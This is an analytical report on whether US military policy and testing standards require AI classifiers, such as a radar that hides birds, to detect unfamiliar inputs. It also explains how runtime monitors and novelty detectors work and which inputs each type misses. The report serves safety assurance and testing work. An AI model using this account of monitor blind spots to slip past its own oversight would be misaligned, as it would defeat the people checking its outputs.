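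The service that owns the weapon must also provide monitoring that shows when a change in the weapon's design or operational environment calls for more testing. People would normally do this over weeks or months. One balloon on one afternoon would hardly count as a changed environment, but a hundred in a month might, if an analyst reviewed the recordings. Alarms from a runtime monitor would make that analyst's work much easier, but the directive does not require them.

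The rules for senior review contain the passage closest to novelty detection. Before such a weapon enters service, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that a "monitoring regime" is in place to detect and address changes in the weapon's surroundings, its use and its "data inputs" that might lead to failures. A novelty detector detects changed data inputs, so including one in the weapon would be one way to satisfy the reviewers. Comparing recorded radar tracks with the training data every month would be another, but it would not catch the balloon until the end of the month.

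The Department of Defense exempts many weapons from senior review. The exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, as well as operator-supervised weapons that defend a manned base or vehicle by engaging objects, rather than people, during "time-critical or saturation attacks". The gun that protects a base from drones qualifies if an operator supervises it. Its programme would then not have to meet the only clause that mentions data inputs, which is part of the senior review, but it would still have to meet the duty to stop or ask, the testing duties and the AI principles.

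The department's definition of an operator-supervised weapon suggests that the exemption exists because the operator must be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. This is a safeguard when the operator can see the mistake in time, but during a saturation attack, when dozens of objects arrive together, the operator has the least time to notice that one of them is a balloon.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the duty to stop or ask. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision that would put notification requirements for such waivers into federal law.

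The directive relies on quick repair for behaviour that comes to light only in service. Testing must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviours that people observe or discover later. Engineers could then add a balloon class to the next version of the classifier, but only after somebody had discovered the first balloon.

### Warning systems and decision support

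The original radar display, which hides birds and warns helicopter crews, falls outside the directive. The Department of Defense excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, along with unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines, and unguided or manually guided munitions. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying potential targets and cueing them to an operator. The directive therefore covers the classifier when it identifies targets for a gun but not when it only feeds a display, even though it has the same blind spot for balloons in both uses.

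It is harder to tell which rule covers decision-support software. Maven, the department's best-known AI project, identifies objects in imagery and video, and GAO says it helps commands locate objects and direct analysts to significant activity. A headquarters may use such software to find targets that many different weapons could then strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would close much of the gap, since an error in the shared software can misdirect every weapon that relies on it. It would also bring much ordinary command software under rules designed for guns and missiles, and the boundary would be hard to draw.

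The directive requires AI in weapons to go through rigorous testing, but it does not specify how many unfamiliar objects a tester should present or how many the weapon must recognise. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore right that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI, but too sweeping in reporting that it does not cover the use of AI.

According to GAO, the department counted 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. For any use that is not part of a weapon, the programme manager has only the memorandums, the Pathway and any White House requirements to follow.

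### What changed in 2026

The secretary of defense made the first change in January 2026, in a memorandum entitled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. According to GAO, it set new timelines for AI development, called for metrics of how much new AI contributes to the mission, and clarified what Responsible AI means. Responsible AI now means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The strategy also makes a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it.

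A usage policy is a supplier's rule about what customers may do with its product. AP describes a dispute over such rules in which the AI company Anthropic wanted contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. Such terms set permitted uses and do not affect whether a classifier recognises a balloon, so the new definition does not change the governability principle. In October, GAO still described Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing the ethical principles. The new definition may still affect programmes indirectly, because a team that must meet a shorter timeline and show its contribution to the mission has less reason to spend months on a detector whose benefit is preventing accidents.

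The second change came on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed a replacement for the Biden administration's 2024 National Security Memorandum 25. The governance framework under the 2024 memorandum included monitoring practices for AI in national security agencies. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), rescinds that memorandum "and associated guidance", which on its natural reading includes the framework. An assessor can no longer cite those monitoring practices as current policy.

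The new memorandum has a standard of its own. Agencies must assure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Two of the definitions bear directly on the balloon:

- Controllability means being able to monitor how a system operates and what results from it, and to take "corrective action" when necessary.
- Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions".

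Controllability resembles the governability principle but omits the word "avoid". The 2020 text calls for an ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, while controllability allows corrective action after they occur, for example after the helicopter has hit the balloon. The definition of controllability also doesn't specify who does the monitoring, and it refers to outcomes rather than inputs, so a programme could meet it with an operator, a log and a switch.

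The definition of robustness is more demanding. In 2020 the Pentagon's lawyers removed "robustness" and the "domain of use" from the Reliable principle, and the White House has now restored the first and something very like the second. A classifier with four labels can't maintain its performance when it meets a balloon if none of those labels fits. The builders would have to let it return "unknown", which requires some way of recognising that the object is unfamiliar, or have another component catch the mistake. The definition therefore gives a programme manager a good argument for novelty detection, at least for wholly new kinds of object. However, it sets no minimum, so "a level of performance" could be a low one.

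The standard also covers more than the directive on weapons. It applies to warning displays and decision-support software as well as guns, across the department and the intelligence agencies. But it binds agency heads rather than manufacturers, and the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's client alert, predicts that the policy pillars will become contract requirements. They would then bind manufacturers.

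One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system on which troops depend without the government's knowledge and approval. If the radar's manufacturer monitored the classifier remotely and shut it down after too many novelty alarms, that arrangement would now need the government's approval, even if its only purpose was safety.

The memorandum leaves the details to later documents. A governance policy for AI in national security systems was due within 90 days, and standard testing methods were due within 120 days for White House review before publication, "where appropriate". Those methods might cover unfamiliar inputs but remain secret, and so might the memorandum's classified annex. The published text defines "AI incident response" to include detecting when a system's performance has degraded, but none of its orders use the term.

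### The overdue update to Directive 3000.09

The same memorandum ordered the secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. The update must ensure that the department adopts AI deliberately and that its systems "respect the chain of command". It must also fit the memorandum's general policy, including the standard that AI be robust and controllable. The memorandum does not require the department to keep or remove the duty to stop or ask, or the clause on changed data inputs.

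By early December there was no public report that the department had issued the update. It may have done so without an announcement, as it did in April when it revised its doctrine for choosing targets, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. But the department published the 2023 directive on its website, so an assessor should check there for a newer version before relying on the old text. Until one appears, the assessor should apply the 2023 text, because the president ordered an update and did not rescind the directive himself.

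Outsiders disagree about how much should change. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them, because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Crowell & Moring warned clients that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. For the radar classifier, the definition of a weapon system may matter more than any new sentence about monitoring, because it determines whether the directive applies.

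The revised targeting doctrine shows why these definitions are under pressure. Bloomberg reports that the doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. Bloomberg adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If AI does begin to initiate actions, detecting unintended consequences will depend mainly on the person monitoring it, who will have less time to notice them.

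### Whether speed loosens the principle

The administration argues that delay is also dangerous. According to the June memorandum, earlier administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" while competitors kept fielding autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the Biden memorandum outdated and says it burdened adoption with "ideological mandates".

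Air defence is the most persuasive example. In September 2026 Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone systems, and ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system. A base without a working drone defence remains in danger while it waits for approval. If a classifier misreads one balloon in a year but stops several attacks, holding it back until somebody perfects a novelty detector could cause more deaths than it prevents.

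Small Wars Journal's critique, *Speed Over Caution* (2026), describes the June memorandum as shifting priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Adm. Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, also urges caution. He can foresee AI determining what to hit, but AP quotes him as saying that people must first be confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

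The governability principle has not changed since 2020, the directive still contains it, and the new definition of robustness covers conditions that the principle does not mention. The wording therefore gives little support to critics who say the government has loosened the principle. Their case about the order of events is stronger. The president withdrew the old framework at once and gave officials three months to write a new policy, while also telling agencies to adopt AI faster. Programmes that moved quickly in those months had fewer detailed monitoring rules to follow.

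Monitoring need not slow adoption. The Pathway presented Responsible AI as a way to adopt AI faster, on the theory that people hesitate to use systems they do not trust. A runtime monitor could support the administration's approach by letting a commander field a classifier early and find out where it fails. Monitoring also matters under the counter-drone order, which bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. New kinds of object in the sky might well count as such a change, but a service would have to know about them before it could ask for another review.

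## Searching defence and civil standards for a detection requirement

Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of AI in weapons but leaves open how many unfamiliar objects a tester should present. If the department had a number, it would probably be one level down, in the manuals that testers follow and the safety standards that contracts cite. Three US documents matter most for the radar classifier:

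- The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, in which testers judge a system under the conditions that troops will face.
- The guidebook on developmental testing that the Department of Defense published in February 2025 covers the earlier tests, which engineers run while they can still change the design.
- The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* is a general standard for system safety. It sets out how to look for hazards in any military system, with or without AI, and how to reduce them.

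An assessor can ask four questions about each standard. Is it mandatory? Does it require systems in use to detect inputs that lie outside their operating domain or differ from their training data? Does it set a metric or a pass mark? Does it apply to military AI?

| Document | Mandatory? | Detection of unfamiliar inputs during use? | Metric or pass mark? | Military AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | Yes, for the department's own organisations | Not required; testers must plan for monitoring and enable detection of data drift | Requires metrics, sets no pass mark | Yes, except reinforcement learning and generative AI |
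| Developmental testing guidebook | No | Where a programme uses runtime assurance, testers verify that the monitor knows when the model is dependable | Describes metrics, leaves minimum levels to the programme | Yes, mainly machine learning |
| MIL-STD-882E | Yes, when a contract cites it | Detection and warning devices, if better safeguards are not feasible or not enough | Grades the risk of mishaps | Yes, as part of any defence system |

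Of the three, the guidebook comes nearest to requiring novelty detection, and it is the one that nobody has to follow.

### Who has to follow them

According to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, instructions and manuals tell the department's staff what they must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it. A test team therefore has to follow the manual but not the guidebook. For systems on an oversight list, the director of operational test and evaluation can approve exceptions to the manual.

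The Department of Defense's manual concentrates on supervised learning, the method behind the radar classifier, because testers have the most mature procedures for it. It leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a strategy from rewards, until better procedures exist. Excluding reinforcement learning matters because the department's guidebook lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among its uses. A gun that had learned its firing strategy through reinforcement learning would still fall under Directive 3000.09, but the manual's rules on test data would not apply to it.

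MIL-STD-882E applies to the manufacturer when a contract cites it, and its general requirements are then the minimum for an acceptable safety effort. Smith's (2012) conference briefing on the standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, includes assessing software's contribution to risk in that mandatory process.

The standard dates from 2012. DeLuca (2024) reported that a working group had identified 62 gaps in it, and that the Air Force would prepare a successor, 882F, in stages if the reviewers recommended one. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists the amended edition of September 2023 as current. The Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local safety supplement dated 1 May, still uses that edition. An assessor will probably find 882E in contracts, but should check whether 882F has appeared since.

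The guidebook is newer, but it explains requirements in terms of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, which the department replaced in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The log, whose latest entry is from April 2026, lists no newer edition of the guidebook. The Department of Defense (2025) has also issued a companion guidebook on autonomous systems, which is guidance too.

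### Unfamiliar objects in the test data

Manual 5000.101 contains the researchers' own term, "out-of-distribution", but it applies the term to test data and not to anything the system must notice.

In the Department of Defense's manual, developers use one dataset to train the model and another to tune it, and they share a third with the testers. The testers keep a further, independent set to themselves, which may not contain any example from the others. It must contain both familiar inputs and "new examples (i.e., out-of-distribution samples)", so that testers can see how the system copes with changing conditions.

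A radar tester therefore has to include some objects that the classifier has never seen. It is important to keep these objects secret, because developers who knew that a balloon was coming could add balloons to the training data. The test would then no longer show how the system handles an unfamiliar object.

To pick such objects, testers have to know what the classifier was trained on. The manual makes the programme manager responsible for giving them access to the training data, and test organisations help write that access into contracts. However, the Department of Defense's guidebook warns that traditional data rights might not give the government key information about a model or its training data.

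However, the manual includes unfamiliar samples to demonstrate robustness. Suppose a tester presents 950 ordinary tracks and 50 balloons, and the classifier labels every ordinary track correctly but calls every balloon a bird. Its accuracy is 95%, which a programme might well accept, and the manual does not require testers to report results for the unfamiliar samples separately. A test of novelty detection would count how many of the 50 balloons the system flagged as unfamiliar, which in this example is none.

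The independent set must use pre-existing scenarios, such as those from defence planning, which probably also limits how unfamiliar the samples are. Planners who never imagined a balloon over the base are unlikely to have included one in a scenario. However, the manual requires the set to allow for spurious or erroneous inputs and to become more comprehensive over time, so testers could add one later.

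The guidebook offers a better way to look for unexpected behaviour than a traditional test plan, in which engineers choose a spread of conditions, test at those points and estimate what happens in between. The traditional approach works for an aircraft because its behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and engineers can use physics to predict where it won't, such as near the speed of sound. They have no comparable theory for predicting where a learned model will fail. According to the Department of Defense, unacceptable performance can occur at scattered points throughout the range of inputs, and traditional methods tend to overestimate how predictable the model is.

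Testers can instead search for failures, using each result to choose the next test. If the radar classifier labels a slow object a bird by a narrow margin, testers might make the object slightly larger in the next test and slightly faster in the one after that, continuing until the label changes. They could use the same method to look for unfamiliar objects that a novelty detector fails to flag.

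The guidebook adds that reviewers of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 will need to establish that objects or environments with too few examples in the training data do not create "an unacceptable risk of unintended engagements". This is close to asking how a programme will handle unfamiliar conditions before the system encounters them. The programme could answer with more data, narrower limits on use, or a detector.

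### Monitoring after the radar enters service

Several of the manual's duties concern the use of systems in the field. The Department of Defense requires the test strategy to include a monitoring plan that identifies changes in the design or environment that may call for more testing. The programme manager must have a strategy to mitigate the risk that inputs encountered in operation disrupt the model's behaviour. Testers must also "enable timely detection of data drift", which is a change over time in the kind of input a model receives.

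This wording sets no deadline for "timely". As with the monitoring duties in Directive 3000.09, a monthly review of recorded tracks would satisfy much of the wording but would not detect the balloon when it appeared.

Another clause comes closer to a detection requirement. Testers must support monitoring and governance of the fielded system, "such as automated alert or disengage systems", and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode "if problematic performance occurs". An automated alert is what the radar operator lacks, but the clause places the duty on testers and mentions alerts only as an example. The trigger is also bad performance, which nobody can see in the balloon case. The other terms an assessor might search for, "operational design domain", "runtime" and "novel", were not found in the public text.

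The guidebook goes further when it discusses *runtime assurance*. In this design, engineers run a learned model alongside a simpler, more dependable program, and a decision module chooses between them for each input. In the radar, the simpler program might sort tracks by speed and height alone and never hide any of them. The decision module would pass on the classifier's label when it rated the classifier as reliable, and otherwise use the simpler program.

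The Department of Defense suggests four questions that such a module might consider:

- Is the system in a condition that the model seldom or never met while it was learning?
- Does the input fall "outside the envelope" of the examples that developers used to train, tune and test the model?
- Is the output unlike those that the model gave while it was learning?
- Would a very small change in the input change the output?

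The second question plainly describes novelty detection, and the first nearly does. A check based on the second might flag the balloon if its echo differed enough from every track in the training data. A check based on the third would not flag it, because "bird" is an ordinary output.

The next passage lists what developmental testing "will need to verify", starting with the monitor's ability to "reliably identify in real time when the ML model is and is not dependable". This clause is more direct than anything in the manual or in the general requirements of MIL-STD-882E. It applies while the system is in use and makes the monitor responsible for detection. Because detection must happen "in real time", the monthly review would not satisfy it.

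It has three weaknesses as a requirement for novelty detection. It applies only if the programme has chosen runtime assurance, which the guidebook leaves to the designers. The four questions are only suggestions, so a module could qualify without addressing the second. Finally, no numerical threshold defines "reliably".

Fourth, the clause refers to whether the model is dependable, which is probably not a weakness, though it looks like one. Dependability is different from familiarity of the input, as the brightened photographs of Guérin and colleagues showed. A monitor of dependability would keep correct answers about unfamiliar inputs, and it should also flag the classifier's misreading of an ordinary drone. Monitoring dependability is therefore a better goal for engineers than monitoring familiarity, though it is harder to achieve.

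The guidebook acknowledges that the design adds work for testers, who must examine two models, the component that switches between them, and the interactions among all three. The Department of Defense describes the choice as one between a system of systems and a single system, both difficult to test.

### Two official readings of "governable"

The 2020 principle leaves it unclear whether the AI or the department must be able to detect unintended consequences. The manual and the guidebook, published within three months of each other, resolve this ambiguity in opposite ways.

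The Department of Defense defines "governable" in the manual's glossary as AI capabilities that fulfil their functions "while possessing the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". This wording no longer mentions the department, so only the AI capabilities can possess the ability, which is the self-monitoring reading.

The Department of Defense guidebook quotes the original principle in one chapter, but restates it in another so that "employing forces have the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". Employing forces are the troops who use the system. This is the organisational reading, so the guidebook treats governability mainly as a matter of testing how people and machines work together.

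The manual has more authority, but a glossary entry is a weak basis for a duty. Its testing procedures also count partly against such a duty, since testers must evaluate "the user's ability to recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors" and how well users can interpret the system's actions when it leaves its expected performance envelope. The manual makes it binding for a test strategy to demonstrate alignment with all five principles, but for specifics it refers testers to the CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit, which is voluntary.

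Under either reading, a programme that relies on its operator still has to be tested. The guidebook allows a person to act as the runtime monitor, but testers must then measure how quickly information reaches that person. Monitoring also has to work when the operator is overloaded, tired or bored. The operator of the display that hides birds would fail as a monitor, because the balloon never appears on the screen.

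### How MIL-STD-882E grades software

Engineers can estimate how often a bearing will fail by running a hundred of them until they wear out. Software does not wear out. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, quotes the standard's explanation that the reliability of software "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware". Safety engineers instead rate how bad a mishap could be and how much control the software has. They use five software control categories:

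| Category | Control that the software has | Radar example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no chance for anyone or anything to detect a fault and step in | The gun fires as soon as the classifier returns "drone" |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but an independent safety mechanism has time to detect a fault and step in | A separate processor can veto each shot |
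| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | The gun fires only if an operator and a second sensor confirm the target |
| 4. Influential | Supplies information for decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | A report counts the week's drones |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no bearing on safety | An archive stores old tracks |

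The bird-hiding display is harder to place. It fires nothing, but helicopter crews may depend on its warnings, so "influential" would understate its role.

The engineers then combine the control category with one of four severity levels to set the *level of rigor*, the minimum analysis and testing for that software. The gun in category 1 could kill someone, so its software would get the most demanding level of rigor.

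Detection matters at the boundary between categories 1 and 2. A programme can move the gun from category 1 to category 2 by adding an independent mechanism that has time to detect a fault and prevent the shot. The manufacturer has a reason to build such a monitor, because the move can reduce the work required. But the monitor has to detect the fault in question. A processor that blocks shots beyond five kilometres would not stop the gun from firing at a balloon three kilometres away that the classifier has labelled a drone, so for that hazard the gun still belongs in category 1.

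More rigour does not by itself lead engineers to build a detector for unfamiliar conditions either. The Department of Defense defines the level of rigor by the confidence it gives that a function "will perform as required". If the requirement is to sort tracks into four classes, engineers can thoroughly verify that the software does so. An engineer who reviewed the requirement itself might ask what happens to a fifth kind of object, and that question is probably the most useful result of the extra rigour.

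The standard is more helpful on what to do about a hazard once somebody has identified it. It ranks the remedies in order of effectiveness. For the balloon that vanishes from the display, they might be:

1. Eliminate the hazard: stop hiding birds, so that no track disappears.
2. Change the design to reduce the risk: hide birds only where helicopters never fly.
3. Add an engineered safeguard: a detector restores any unfamiliar track to the screen automatically.
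4. Add a warning device: a detector alerts the operator, who decides what to do.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment: tell the operator to turn off the filter before a helicopter takes off.

Novelty detection comes third on this list if the detector acts and fourth if it only warns, which is a fair reason to question the assumption that a detector is the obvious answer. The simplest way to deal with the balloon might be to allow more clutter on the screen.

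The list also discourages programmes from relying entirely on an attentive operator. For hazards that could cause death or other severe harm, such as a helicopter crash, the Department of Defense warns that using signage, procedures, training and protective equipment "as the only risk reduction method should be avoided". The word "should" makes this a recommendation, so a programme could depart from it but would need a good explanation.

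All of this depends on somebody recording the hazard. The programme and the contractor keep a log of identified hazards, the risk of each and the measures against it, and they must verify that those measures work. The log will have an entry for "balloon" only if someone has thought of balloons. A more general entry, such as "the classifier gives a confident label to an object of unknown type", covers balloons, kites and other objects nobody has thought of, and the programme must then say what it will do about them. An assessor who reads only one document from a programme could reasonably choose the hazard log and look for that entry.

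MIL-STD-882E gives engineers considerable latitude in how they meet it. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) observes that the standard does little to define specific mitigation strategies matched to the level of risk. The paper details how to apply ISO 26262, a civil safety standard for road vehicles, in a military setting.

### Civil and allied standards

Civil standards can enter a military programme when a contract or a manufacturer adopts them. The guidebook's example is UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. It calls for feedback from the field to identify risks from a changing, open world and from "unforeseen heavy-tail events", which are rare events that developers did not anticipate. The Department of Defense infers that engineers could diagnose failures from this feedback only if runtime monitoring had recorded the system's state at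 the time.

Monitoring of this kind helps engineers investigate a failure afterwards but does not warn operators while the system is running. When a standard requires runtime monitoring, an assessor therefore has to check whether the monitor raises an alarm or only keeps a record.

Other civil candidates are the AI guidance and rule proposals of EASA, the European aviation regulator; ARP6983/ED-324, an aviation standard from SAE and EUROCAE; and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles. Civil aviation is a sensible place to begin, since Dario and colleagues already treat the operating domain of runway-landing software as checkable by a monitor. But the scene a landing monitor has to check is fairly well defined, whereas an air-defence radar has to handle whatever an enemy sends up.

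The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not fill the gap. The exemption would cover the radar classifier at an air base. If an operator also used the classifier to watch for drones at a civilian airport, the Act could apply.

Allied forces have their own documents. The UK has JSP 936, on dependable AI in defence. NATO's Data and AI Review Board has a certification standard and a toolkit, and the European Defence Agency produced work on trustworthy AI in 2025. These all concern defence, so they avoid the applicability problem that civil standards have.

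The answers for the three US documents do not apply to these allied or civil texts. An assessor has to answer the same questions from the current edition of each text, and should look for a clause that obliges the system itself to recognise inputs outside its operating domain. The assessor should also check whether the clause uses "shall" or "should", and whether it calls for an alarm in time to act.

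### Whether a pass mark would be premature

A standard can reasonably require monitoring without setting a number, because the right number depends on the job. The Department of Defense gives the example of a device that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards the developer only for detecting attacks, training will tend to make the device sound the alarm at the slightest sign of one. Suppose it takes a sample every minute and wrongly flags one clean sample in a hundred. Troops would then have about 14 false alarms a day and would soon stop putting on their masks. The same error rate might be tolerable in a laboratory that tests ten samples a week.

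According to the guidebook, it is "almost never" ideal to train a model for a generic, balanced score. Developers may need to build several versions with different penalties for misses and false alarms, so that commanders can compare the trade-offs and choose. Commanders could not make that choice if a standard fixed a detection rate for every system.

Another problem with novelty detection is that nobody can list everything unfamiliar. A detector might flag 90% of balloons but only 10% of kites, giving it a detection rate of 50% on an equal mixture. A standard that required a detection rate of 80% without specifying the objects would let the manufacturer pass by choosing balloons, but publishing the list of objects would let the manufacturer train the detector on them.

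Another argument against setting a pass mark now is that the science is immature. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Department of Defense's testing office, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging". The guidebook states that theoretical understanding of learned models is limited and has yet to produce practical tools for mapping where they perform well, and that quantifiable metrics for the ethical principles are "not well established". On this view, any pass mark written today would be a guess that looked like knowledge, and programmes would be stuck with it for years.

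A poorly chosen numerical requirement can also do harm. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical performance measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, and it favours revising metrics repeatedly. The guidebook compares the problem to an office that rewards staff for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy forms. A manufacturer might meet a required detection rate by flagging everything odd, including the brightened photographs that the model could have labelled correctly.

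These arguments are strong against a single pass mark for all military AI, but much weaker against requiring each programme to declare its own. The Department of Defense already requires test strategies to include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and to explain how the programme will derive others suited to its mission. Recall is the share of true cases that a model finds, so for a novelty detector it is the detection rate. The manual sets no minimum for any of these metrics, and nobody seems to consider it premature to report them. Adding the detection rate and the false alarm rate on the withheld unfamiliar samples would be a small amendment.

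MIL-STD-882E, a Department of Defense standard, offers another precedent. Engineers rate the probability of each mishap from "frequent" to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A mishap that could kill someone is a high risk if it is likely to occur sometime in an item's life, and a serious risk if it is unlikely but possible. In both cases, the users' representative must formally concur before anyone accepts the risk. Programmes must document any numerical definitions of probability they use. Engineers record these numbers even for hazards they understand imperfectly.

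The lack of a numerical pass mark also causes problems. Under the guidebook's clause on monitors, testers should verify that a monitor works "reliably", but two honest testers could watch the same monitor miss 20 balloons in 100 and disagree about whether it had passed. The guidebook also describes failures of self-driving cars, including one car that dragged a pedestrian and caused life-threatening injuries. The analysis it cites found weaknesses in oversight, design, maintenance and testing, and under oversight it listed the absence of state-mandated standards for design and operation. The case shows that waiting for better science is risky, since manufacturers field systems in the meantime. It does not prove that a pass mark would have prevented the injury, because a standard would have addressed only one of the four weaknesses.

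The objection therefore justifies leaving the number out of a general standard, but not out of a contract. The people who write the radar's requirements know how many tracks it handles in a day, how many alarms its operators can deal with, and how much harm a missed balloon could do.

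## Choosing a novelty detector and knowing what it can show

Most novelty detectors turn each input into a single number and raise an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. They compute the number in different ways, so they miss different inputs. If a contract asks only for "a novelty detector", the buyer could get one that repeatedly flags ambiguous birds but misses the balloon.

In lecture slides, Dietterich (2021), a computer scientist at Oregon State University, lists four threats to a classifier's competence. The input may lie near the boundary between two classes, be of a kind whose training labels were unreliable, be of a kind that was rare in the training data, or belong to a class that the training data did not contain. An ordinary classifier returns a label in all four cases. The balloon belongs to a class missing from the training data, but some of the most popular detectors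 respond mainly to inputs near a class boundary.

### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a detector gives higher numbers to inputs that look more familiar. Three ordinary tracks get 9, 7 and 4, and two balloons get 5 and 2. The ordinary track has the higher number in five of the six possible pairs of a track and a balloon, so the detector's *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is 5/6, or about 0.83. In general, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher number than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

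AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but a radar in service has to run at one threshold. Papers therefore also report *FPR95*, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) counts familiar inputs as positive, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) also sets its threshold on familiar inputs. FPR95 is then the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector misses when it wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. Guérin and colleagues count a rejection as positive, as engineers who build monitors often do. FPR95 would then be the false alarm rate at a detection rate of 95%.

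The choice of positive class makes a large difference. Suppose a detector with an FPR95 of 60% processes 1,000 ordinary tracks and 20 balloons in a day. If familiar inputs are the positive class, the operator gets 50 false alarms and the detector misses 12 balloons. If unfamiliar inputs are the positive class, the operator gets 600 false alarms and the detector misses one balloon. An assessor who reads "FPR95" in a manufacturer's brochure should ask which class is positive.

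### Detectors based on class scores

The detector that needs the least computation uses the shares that the classifier already produces. It takes the largest share, called the *maximum softmax probability*, and raises the alarm when that value is low. Li and colleagues observe that this old, simple method still tends to match the best results, even on the more sophisticated benchmarks.

The *energy score* uses the raw class scores, before softmax converts them into shares:

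energy = −ln [exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + … + exp(score K)]

Here K is the number of classes. Energy is high when all the raw scores are low, so a high value raises the alarm. Softmax discards this information, as two tracks in a classifier with only three classes show:

| Raw scores | Sum of exponentials | Largest share | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 0 | 403.4 + 2.7 + 1.0 = 407.1 | 403.4 / 407.1 = 0.99 | −ln 407.1 = −6.0 |
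| 1, −4, −5 | 2.718 + 0.018 + 0.007 = 2.743 | 2.718 / 2.743 = 0.99 | −ln 2.743 = −1.0 |

The second set of scores is the first with 5 subtracted from each, so the largest share is the same for both tracks and no threshold on it can separate them. An energy threshold of −3 flags the second track and passes the first.

The energy detector would still miss the balloon that came into radar range at the start. The balloon's raw scores of 1, 0, 2 and 6 give an energy of about −6.0, so it would pass as easily as the first track. If the other scores stayed the same, its bird score would have to drop from 6 to about 2 for the detector to flag it at the threshold of −3.

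Li and colleagues found that detectors of this type can both flag familiar inputs and miss unfamiliar ones. They used models trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of these photographs show more than one object, so the correct label can be uncertain even when the photograph is familiar. The detectors separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They did about as well as chance on striped textures, which belong to none of the 1,000 classes but which the model labeled as confidently as familiar photographs. In the radar, such a detector would flag a large bird that moves like a small drone and miss a balloon whose echo the model confidently labels as a bird.

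### Detectors based on distance

Just before it computes its class scores, a neural network describes the input as a list of numbers called features. A distance-based detector compares this list with the lists for the training examples. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far the input lies from the centre of the nearest class, taking into account how widely the training examples spread in each direction:

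distance² = smallest value over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the input's feature list, μ_c is the average feature list for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the spread of the features.

Suppose the formula uses two unrelated features, and bird tracks centre on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in the first feature and 0.1 in the second. A track at (2, 0) then has a squared distance of 2²/1² = 4, and a track at (0, 0.5) has a squared distance of 0.5²/0.1² = 25. The second track is closer to the centre in ordinary distance but much more unusual for a bird, because birds vary so little in the second feature.

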